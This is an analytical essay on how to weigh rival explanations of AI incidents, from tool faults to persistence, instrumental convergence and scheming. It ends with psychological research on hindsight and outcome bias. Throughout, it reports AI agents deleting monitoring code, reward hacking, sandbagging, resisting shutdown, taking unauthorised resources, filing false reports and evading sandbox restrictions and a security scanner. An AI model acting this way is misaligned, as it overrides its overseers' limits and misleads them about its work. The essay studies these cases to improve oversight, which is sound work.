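# Weighing rival explanations of an AI incident before drawing alignment lessons

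## What an AI incident is and why its cause matters

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. Companies, regulators and outside researchers investigate incidents both to fix the system that failed and to learn whether they can conclude anything about other AI systems. Evidence that is sufficient for the fix is often too weak to support conclusions about other systems.

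Suppose a company catches its coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision, deleting the code that monitors the agent's actions. The log would show the same command and the same missing file whether the agent was trying to speed up the program or escape monitoring. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains how the company's response depends on which it was. If the agent deleted the monitoring code because it was slowing the program down, a crude filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if the agent meant to escape monitoring, it may find a way around the filter, and the company needs sturdier and more expensive protection.

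Whether the deletion counts as an incident depends on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared existing definitions and found that they differ on whether near misses count. The OECD requires actual harm to people, infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment, and so, broadly, does the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". The public AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm". Under the narrower definitions, an agent that deletes its monitoring but is caught within the hour has not caused an incident. The broader definition is better for studying causes, because a near miss and a disaster can have the same cause and differ only in whether somebody noticed in time.

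California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most capable models, comes close to including motive in its definition of an incident. One of its "critical safety incidents" is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but it need not have harmed anyone. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A deletion meant to deceive the developer may therefore be reportable under this clause, while one done to save time probably is not, so the legal duty to report can depend on a motive that is not clear from the log.

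Incident counts alone are also weak evidence of danger. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents, disclosed from 2022 to 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Many of the rest were demonstrations by researchers looking for weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues point out that the 24% describes their collection and does not measure the risk of using an agent.

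### The parts of an agent

Here, a model is a trained network that takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running commands, editing files, browsing websites or sending messages. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agents pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

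A model acts through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The scaffold assembles what the model reads and carries out what the model writes. A faulty scaffold can cause a failure by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because it never receives all the error messages.

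A safeguard is a barrier that does not depend on the model's judgement, such as a filter, a permission limit or an isolated test environment. If the company had made its monitoring code read-only, that would have been a safeguard. An instruction to leave the code alone would not have been one, because it works only if the model follows it.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Investigators often look there first for the reason behind an action, but Ezell and colleagues warn that the chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action.

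Reinforcement learning is the part of training that matters most for questions of motive. Human raters, another model or automatic tests score the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The model learns what earns a high score, which may differ from what the designers wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. The company suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial separately, but even the people who had made the changes had only a hypothesis.

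Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes the underlying fault as exploiting the training signal to optimise a proxy instead of the goal. In one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which are automatic checks of whether code works.

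### Misalignment, mistakes and instrumental convergence

Misalignment is a tendency to act against what developers or users intend. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a stricter definition, borrowed from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Under that definition, a bad action counts as misalignment only if the system knew that the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway. If the system caused harm without realising it, the action was a mistake. Scheming is a narrower kind of misalignment in which the model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. A model that openly games a test may be misaligned, but it is not scheming.

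Real cases do not always fit these categories neatly. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on telling such causes apart, traced the shortcuts of a model called Kimi K2 Thinking to a genuine disposition towards less effort, but could not establish whether the model believed it was defying the user. This behaviour is more than a slip but falls short of misalignment in the demanding sense. Other failures may have no consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide model errors into a systematic part and a part that varies between attempts, and ask whether failing systems pursue wrong goals or act incoherently.

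Words like "knew" and "meant" need a weaker sense when applied to a model than when applied to a person. The Alignment Forum post treats a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. It leaves open whether a model has a single, human-like mind, and notes that one part of a network might drive an action while another part represents that action as bad.

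Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and access. It is the main theoretical reason to suspect that an agent caught deleting its monitoring was pursuing a larger goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

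*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, makes the argument with a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot chooses whatever actions best serve that goal. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it places very low value on any action that lets this happen and will act to prevent it. The argument doesn't assume that the robot fears death or is hostile. The same reasoning applies to resources, because more energy, matter and computing time help with almost any goal.

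In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual form. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom disliked calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He observed that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody calls that a drive. His argument for self-preservation applies only if the agent has a goal that reaches some way into the future and is capable enough to see that surviving would help.

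Researchers dispute how much follows from the thesis. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential danger from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems establish one. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as a conditional claim that needs testing, since agents with different goals may also adopt different intermediate strategies. The thesis gives investigators a reason to consider escape from monitoring as a possible cause of an incident. It cannot show that escape was the cause in this case, because an agent whose only goal was a faster program would have deleted the same file.

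### Three questions about one event

Accounts of an incident tend not to separate what happened, why it was possible, and why the model did it. These questions require different evidence, and investigators can answer some with much more confidence than others.

For the deleted monitoring code, records establish which command ran, when, and under whose account. The deletion was possible because somebody gave the agent write access to the code that monitored it, and nobody had to approve the change. What made the incident possible is also a major question in the case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But knowing how the monitoring code was deleted and why the deletion was possible doesn't explain why the model issued the command, since an agent that was tidying up could have used the same access as one that was trying to escape monitoring.

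Ezell and colleagues apply a similar division to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. This was possible because the assistant could read the inbox and its scaffold neither caught the malicious text coming in nor stopped the data going out. It is unclear why the model followed the hidden instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. To decide between these explanations, investigators would want the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning text. The public advisories describe the attack but leave out both.

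Their general scheme sorts causes into system factors such as training and scaffolding, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and cognitive errors, meaning observable flaws in how the agent takes in information, decides and acts. These categories do not match the three questions one to one. Training, for instance, is a system factor, but it helps explain why the model acted as it did. A single event can have causes of all three kinds, so a missing safeguard does not rule out a bad motive and is still a fault when there was one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise treats the reason for an action as a further question in its audits. When a model goes along with a harmful request, the company wants to know whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and carried on.

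An alignment lesson is a claim about how models will behave on other tasks and with other tools, so it depends on why the model acted as it did. The company can sensibly make its monitoring code read-only whatever the agent's motive was. But that repair doesn't establish whether the same model would disable a different monitor in a different program. If the agent wanted speed, we would expect it to remove other slow code too, and to leave a monitor alone when it doesn't slow the program. If the agent wanted to escape, the monitor should be at risk even when removing it saves no time. Attributing a motive means predicting what the model will do in new situations, so one event with several possible motives supports several incompatible lessons.

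### Two errors

Investigators can mistakenly read a motive into an accident. Gerson and Aditya, researchers in the MATS fellowship programme for AI safety, rebuilt a test that seemed to show models protecting themselves. In the test, the model learns that it is being evaluated for deployment, then opens a document stating that developers will not deploy a model that scores above 50% in arithmetic and will instead remove some of its abilities through a procedure called "unlearning". DeepSeek R1, which could score near 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

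R1's chain of thought often points to a misunderstanding, even though the low scores look like deliberate failure for the sake of survival. It often quoted a line about determining whether R1 could be deployed, combined it with the 50% rule, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya rewrote the materials in two ways to remove the misunderstanding while still stating the consequences. Low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2% of runs, close to R1's ordinary error rate. With OpenAI's o3, they fell from 31.6% to zero. The rewriting also made the threat less prominent, by burying it in longer text or marking it as a matter for developers, so the drop doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of confusion. It is still strong evidence against a robust urge to survive, because such an urge should have persisted despite a change of layout.

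False alarms of this kind waste money and effort. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a history of sensational stories about AI behaviour also makes a future true case harder to believe.

The opposite error is to treat a real warning as a routine operations problem. The company logs the deletion as a permissions fault, tightens the permissions and closes the ticket. If the agent did mean to escape monitoring, every running copy of the model still has that tendency. Gerson and Aditya expect under-reaction to be the default while the motive stays ambiguous. A capable misaligned model would also tend to act when it has an innocent explanation available, so some of the cases most worth catching will look like accidents.

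It is easy to explain an AI incident by saying the model was confused. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That*, a companion post to Gerson and Aditya's work, complained that people offer this explanation extremely often, even when a model has repeatedly recognised feigned confusion as a way to get away with misbehaviour. The commenter thought experiments like Gerson and Aditya's were worthwhile but inaccurate for o3 in particular, and warned against applying conclusions about one model to another. An innocent explanation that fits R1 therefore needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to o3.

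*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours for which closer study found what it calls benign explanations. These cases are good grounds for refusing to infer intent from an action alone. They do not show how likely a benign explanation is in the next case, because they were chosen to illustrate that point and many come from artificial tests. In one of the ten, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps that users would not have endorsed, apparently because its push to finish the task outweighed the risk. That explanation is benign in the sense that the model was not scheming, but anyone who gives such a model access to a live system still has reason to worry. An authoritative first account does not settle which error is the more immediate danger either, since the official explanation of the 2026 incidents involving Claude changed within weeks.

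## The main rival explanations and what each predicts

Most explanations of AI incidents fall into about ten types, ranging from a faulty tool to scheming. The log of a single event rarely rules out more than a few of them. To separate the rest, investigators need situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. Four changes are particularly useful: clarifying the instructions, removing the task, leading the model to expect that nobody is watching, and giving the model something to gain by hiding what it did.

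### From faulty tools to scheming

The most mundane explanation is a fault in a tool or its configuration. The agent that deleted its monitoring code may have requested a harmless clean-up that a broken script turned into a deletion. If so, rewording the instructions won't help, and the failure should recur whenever the broken script runs.

A person may also have told the agent to take the harmful action. An attacker can plant instructions in an email, as in the EchoLeak case, or the user may have asked for the action and left that out of the complaint. If so, deleting the text that contains the request should end the behaviour, even if the agent's official task stays the same.

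Unclear or conflicting instructions are a common cause of incidents. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks, and most of the incidents it had flagged so far came from agents misunderstanding their instructions. This makes the mundane explanation more likely at the outset in an ordinary case. However, the finding covers only incidents that one company noticed among its own agents, so it would not include a model that hid its actions well.

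Lack of skill or confusion can look like bad intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make another model better at mathematics. It often copied the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which looks like cheating. It stopped when the scaffold made it write down after each turn whether it risked doing this, and the post attributed the behaviour to poor judgement. The reminder could also have deterred a model that knew it was cheating, so the result favours poor judgement but doesn't rule out deliberate cheating.

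A model may also act badly because it thinks the situation is a test or a game. The same post reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated on puzzles and that prompting rarely stopped it, but that most of the cheating disappeared when the opponent was a human. Some Gemini models recognised that a test was probing for a particular bad action and then took that action on purpose. When Anthropic rebuilt its 2026 incidents as simulations, the models it tried took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. If this explanation is right, a model should behave better when it has convincing evidence that the consequences are real. The effect of telling the model that nobody is watching is harder to interpret, because the model may take the message as part of the test.

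Excessive persistence means the model keeps working on its task when it should stop and report an obstacle. We expect such a model to try permitted methods first and turn to unauthorized ones only after those fail. It has little reason to deceive its user, who wanted the task done.

Reward hacking learned in training is more of a habit. Shortcuts that once raised the model's score should appear wherever something resembles a score, and become less common where nothing does. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* recounts how Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced a hundredfold speed-up in programming for graphics chips, but the AI turned out to have exploited a bug and disabled the evaluation. A model with this habit may also misreport its results, because work that looks successful scores well.

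The remaining three explanations involve instrumental convergence or hidden goals. A model may work out that extra access, or staying switched on, would help with its current job. That reason should no longer apply once the job ends, or earlier if the access stops being useful. A general drive for survival or power, by contrast, should appear across unrelated tasks and when there is no task at all.

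In a University of California study covered by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other models from shutdown. A goal of finishing their own task doesn't obviously explain this. The researchers suggested that models imitate human protectiveness in their training data or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves a drive for the model's own survival, though the behaviour might seem to point to one.

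Scheming also involves secrecy, so a scheming model's behaviour should depend on its chance of getting caught. Investigators tested for this after Kimi took shortcuts by letting the model choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A scheming model should choose a narrow review more often after a shortcut than after honest work, and Kimi never did. The investigators warned that this result could be misleading because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up.

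### The predictions side by side

The table gives the usual direction of each prediction, assuming that the change alters one thing and leaves the rest of the situation alone.

| Explanation | Instructions made clear | Task removed | Model expects no observer | Concealment would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or configuration fault | No change | Recurs whenever the faulty part runs | No change | No hiding |
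| Outside attacker or prompting user | Little change, unless the model learns whom to obey | Continues while the harmful request remains | No change | Hides only if the request calls for it |
| Unclear or conflicting instructions | Large fall | Ends with the conflict | No change | No hiding |
| Lack of skill or confusion | Falls only if the wording caused the confusion | Ends, but similar errors appear in other hard tasks | No change | No deliberate hiding, though reports may be wrong |
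| Belief that it is a test or game | Falls if the model learns that the consequences are real | Ends if the task made the situation look like a puzzle | Hard to predict | May hide things as a move in the game |
| Excessive persistence at the task | Partial fall | Ends | Little change | Gets around barriers but tells the user |
| Reward hacking learned in training | Small fall where the habit is strong | Ends when there is nothing to score | Rises if checks are weaker, falls if nobody will score the work | Makes the result look better than it is |
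| Instrumental reasoning confined to the task | Large fall if the rule clearly outranks the task | Ends | Rises if oversight stood in the way | Hides what would get the task stopped |
| General drive for survival or power | Partial fall at most | Continues | Rises if observers would intervene | Hides what would cost it access or survival |
| Scheming | May fall for show | Continues where it serves the hidden goal | Rises | Hides from users and developers |

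Among the explanations that involve a motive, only a general drive and scheming predict that the behaviour will continue without the task. Removing the task is therefore the most useful test for anyone who suspects power-seeking. Clarifying the instructions is less decisive because several explanations predict at least some improvement, and a scheming model might comply for a while because it has learned which behaviour people notice.

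No single column is enough to identify the cause. A persistent model and a confused one may both behave the same unwatched as watched, so investigators would need to vary the task's difficulty to tell them apart. The predictions listed for scheming are also the easiest to fit to the evidence afterwards, because almost any good behaviour is compatible with a model waiting for a better opportunity. Anyone who proposes scheming should say in advance what the model would do if it were not scheming.

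### Why access gained for a task is weak evidence of a drive

Suppose an agent obtains a password it shouldn't have and uses it to finish its job. A general drive for power and plain persistence both predict this, and an observation that two explanations predict about equally well does little to favour either. OpenAI reported that, during an evaluation, its o1 model gained access to tools it was not supposed to have. According to Transformer, the company saw "key elements of instrumental convergence" in this. The description is fair, since the model acquired access as a means to an end. But the end was its assigned task, so the episode can't show whether o1 would seek access without a task.

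Better evidence would be a model taking more access than the task needs, keeping it after finishing, or giving up some success at the task to get it, because persistence predicts none of these behaviors.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested a related contrast. They built seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, which varied factors such as how clear the rules were, how high the stakes were, and whether the official procedure worked. Ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

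The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including some in versions where the rules allowed it. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the count from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Vague rules added 4.8 percentage points and permission added 6.2. Making the task critical changed nothing, and describing the stakes as existential made almost no difference.

The comparison most relevant to motive kept permission constant but made the shortcut useless for the task. Models' use of the shortcut fell by 7.6 points, to almost nothing. If the models had a strong general drive for resources or survival, they should still have taken at least some of these permitted shortcuts. The result is only modest evidence against such a drive in these models, because some of the shortcuts offered little that a power-seeker would want.

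The order of events also fits persistence or task-bound reasoning. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the recorded runs and confirmed 83 of the shortcuts. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first. When GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after the permitted steps, it took the credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

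In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, which had produced 57 of the 86 cases, 13 of 18 runs took the shortcut when the official route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18. Clearer rules made the shortcut much less common but did not eliminate it. This result is closer to the table's prediction for persistence than to the one for unclear instructions.

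Some of the final reports were false. In one run, Gemini Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users' intentions and said that false reports don't by themselves establish deliberate deception. Still, secrecy, the main feature that separates scheming from persistence, can be hard to judge from such reports, because the same false sentence may come from an attempt to make the work look finished or an attempt to hide something.

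### Narrow and general instrumental convergence

A commenter on Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study of models that interfered with a shutdown command, distinguished two forms of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, the model resists shutdown only because it would prevent the model from finishing its current task. That reason disappears if the task is finished or shutdown would no longer interrupt it. In the general form, reinforcement learning has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. The commenter thought that instruction-following and the narrow form fully explained the results, so the general form was possible but not needed to explain them.

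Another commenter argued that the difference between the two forms was too small to matter. A convergent goal is by definition useful for many tasks, so the behaviour would spread if a model just noticed this more often. On this view, a model could start each session with a new goal, work out again that staying on would help, and so resist shutdown in almost every session without any lasting goal of survival. The commenter also thought that the success of clearer instructions was weaker evidence than it seemed. The model might still recognise that preventing shutdown is useful but, for now, give higher priority to following instructions.

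That last point distinguishes finding power useful from pursuing it, which are often conflated. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes the usual thesis as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. A model can find power useful and still not pursue it if something else, such as an instruction, outweighs the benefit. The model's compliance therefore doesn't establish that it never saw the advantage of refusing.

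The two commenters disagreed mainly about how much control developers have. If a model's goals come from its instructions in each session, developers can add constraints and state that these take priority over the task. The first commenter considered this a fairly tractable problem and worried much more about goals that persist across sessions. The second expected such constraints to stop only the behaviour they name, and expected the pull of instrumental reasoning to grow as developers train models on longer tasks. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, partly supports both views. Clearer and stronger instructions changed how often models resisted shutdown, but the placement of those instructions also had a surprising effect.

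One experiment bears on whether reinforcement learning instils a general drive. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training, which ended with reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. Another AI model judged OLMo's responses to 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown and copying itself. The share showing instrumental reasoning was 25.0% after training on example answers. It rose to 38.2% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end.

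So reinforcement learning does not make this reasoning steadily more common in every model. The peak is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at that point, compared with 88% at the end. The results also don't show what the model would do with real tools, or whether it had any inner goal. Training an agent for days of independent work may create different pressures.

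If the narrow explanation is right, the model will probably do something similar when another rule or barrier stands in the way of an assigned task. The explanation gives no reason to expect the model to seek power when idle. Narrow convergence can still cause serious harm, because companies mostly deploy agents to carry out tasks, and many of those tasks run into barriers.

### Explanations at different levels

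Many explanations that seem to compete describe different parts of the same chain of causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow this idea from aviation and other fields that study human error, where an investigation may cover everything from company policy to one pilot's mistake. In their sequence, system factors make a failure more likely, contextual factors trigger it, and a cognitive error occurs immediately before the harm.

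Cognitive errors can be divided by the point at which the agent goes wrong. A coding assistant adding a payment service to a website, for example, could make four kinds of error. It makes an observation error if it overlooks code that already does part of the job, and an understanding error if it doesn't grasp that subscriptions require repeated billing. Building its own form for card details when a safer one was available is a decision error, and leaving out error handling is an execution error.

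The ten explanations belong to different parts of this scheme. A reward that reinforces the wrong goal is a system factor, and the framework lists instrumental power-seeking as one possible result. Conflicting instructions are part of the context. Forgetting a goal, or ranking two goals in the wrong order, is a decision-making error. Causes of all three kinds could therefore contribute to the same incident, and proving one would not refute the others. For example, an agent could delete its monitoring code because training had rewarded speed, the request for a faster program did not mention the monitor, and the agent failed to consider asking first.

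Explanations are rivals when they give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, either the agent had lost track of the rule when it acted, or it still had the rule available and overrode it. Investigators waste effort when they try to choose between "bad training" and "unclear instructions", because both can be true.

The boundaries are not always sharp. A reward function is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy. The framework has a more serious limitation for questions of motive, because it classes both manipulating a user into buying something and misreading a file as cognitive errors. This is convenient for classification, but the label does not distinguish a misaligned agent from one that made a mistake.

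### The OpenAI model that posted in public

An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 20 July 2026 illustrates most of these difficulties. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work independently for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI then tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement.

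OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions say to submit results publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour getting past restrictions in its test environment that blocked external access, then posted. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

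Commentators broadly accept these facts but disagree about the cause. OpenAI stresses the model's persistence, saying that it often kept trying when it met such restrictions, whereas earlier models stopped. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training for better recall of instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

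Foretellix (2026), a post from the technology chief's blog at a company that tests complex systems such as self-driving cars, attributes the incident to a failure to recognise which instruction had more authority. The contest rules were a legitimate part of the job, but they could not override an explicit restriction from OpenAI. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, explicit instructions take precedence over text found in a task, and a model facing ambiguity should ask before doing anything costly or irreversible.

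Foretellix then checked the public tests for those rules. The general clause on the order of authority had 47 test prompts, but there were none for the clause on users who implicitly hand authority to material the model reads, or for the two clauses on confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it tests agents' behaviour internally, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, the finding suggests that weak testing by the company was one cause, and that would be a fault whatever the model's motive.

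Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the model severely misaligned. He thinks it used early forms of instrumental convergence to complete its assignment against its user's obvious wishes. He doubts that forgetting was the real problem, writing that "goals are trumping instructions."

The three readings make different predictions about a rerun:

| Reading | Main cause | What a rerun should show |
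|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction, one of the problems OpenAI reports | The model no longer retained the restriction late in a long run | Repeating the restriction just before the model posts should prevent the violation |
| Confused authority, from Foretellix | The model gave the contest's rules too much weight | The violation should occur in short runs too, and end when the instructions state which rule wins |
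| Goal over instruction, from Zvi | The drive to complete the task outweighed a known restriction | The model should be able to state the restriction correctly and still break it |

No single explanation covers the whole episode. The model may have chosen GitHub because it forgot the restriction or misjudged its authority, but neither mistake explains why it spent an hour getting past a barrier that should have been a strong hint that posting outside was off limits. Persistence explains the hour, but not why the model preferred one instruction to the other. OpenAI's remark that earlier models gave up "on the PR part", meaning the public submission, suggests that they had also begun to follow the contest's rules. If so, earlier models had the same weakness in handling the conflicting instructions, and it led to an incident this time because the model was more persistent and skilled.

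A second case in OpenAI's account makes simple forgetting less convincing as a general explanation. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model disguised the credential and tried again, writing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. So it knew it was defeating a safeguard, though it may still have believed the user would approve.

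That openness counts against scheming, which would give the model a reason to hide its actions from its user. But the evidence is biased. Zvi points out that these models mostly revealed themselves by reporting their finished work, and that an escape for some other purpose might never have come to light. The known cases are therefore better evidence that persistence explains them than that nothing else is happening.

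There is also little sign of a general drive for power. The public post and the search for solutions both served an assigned task. One lesser incident fits this pattern less well. After a computing resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines belonging to its user, and tried and failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for this. A clumsy search for the missing resource would explain it, but so would a tendency to collect access, and the description is too brief to tell which is right.

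OpenAI paused the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained it to remember instructions better and added a monitor that examines a whole run instead of single actions. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that the monitor works on known problems but weak evidence about the cause, because a monitor can catch a misaligned action equally well whether the model lost track of its instructions or deliberately disregarded them.

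Foretellix suggests a broader set of tests that vary who gave each instruction, whether the action can be reversed, and when in the run the conflict arises. Violations that cluster late in long runs would support the memory explanation, while violations that are just as common in the first few minutes would point to confused authority or a goal that outweighs the rules. OpenAI's account does not break violations down by timing.

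## How hindsight, outcomes and stories distort explanations

Everyone who has tried to explain why OpenAI's model posted its results on GitHub already knew that it had. Before the run, the contest's rules and the model's habit of pushing past barriers were two facts among many, though they now look like obvious warnings. Psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's account of what led to it. They have also studied why well-told stories persuade and why people are quick to see intention in behaviour. Most of these errors can favour either an alarming or a reassuring explanation.

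### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome, once it is known, as more foreseeable than it was. Fischhoff ran the founding experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups read a false ending.

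English-speaking students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students, and in every one the outcome seemed more likely to the people who thought it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The rise was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is a concern for AI incidents because many are surprises.

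The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those given no ending rated it 4.28, those who read that the British won rated it 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. An investigator makes the same kind of judgement when picking the important lines out of a long log. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, writing about Pearl Harbor, that a signal is always clear after the event. OpenAI has said of one of its own incidents that early signals stood out in hindsight.

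Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely on average. In a third experiment, students guessed how other people, who didn't know the ending, had answered. They credited those people with much of their own hindsight (8.7 points). Similarly, a reviewer who knows that an agent escaped its test environment will tend to think that the engineers could have predicted it, and may blame them unfairly.

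Part of the shift can be reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four indistinguishable wars, of which the Gurkhas won two. If the judge then learns of another Gurkha victory, they should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances. Similarly, an agent's first escape is evidence that such agents escape more readily than people had thought. The mistake is to assume that the engineers had that evidence before the escape.

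Hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size on another scale. If we pick at random one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't, a difference of 0.39 means the first will give the outcome a higher probability about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the knowledge had no effect.

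Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations in 890 participants. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons combined. Hindsight is therefore a reason to check a claim that a company missed a warning, but not enough to dismiss it. Records from before the incident, such as a bug report or a message raising concerns, can show whether anyone noticed the warning then.

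### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It can occur even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated it by giving people all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. His doctor went ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

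Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points, although in nearly half of the comparisons a student gave both versions the same score. Every student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answers, so the design probably understated the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, showed each person only one version and found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among people who thought outcomes should not count.

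Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If reviewers can't see what the decision-maker knew, a bad result gives them some reason to suspect a bad decision, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. Outsiders who judge an AI company are often in this position. As they obtain more of the company's records, they should give less weight to the amount of damage when judging its decisions.

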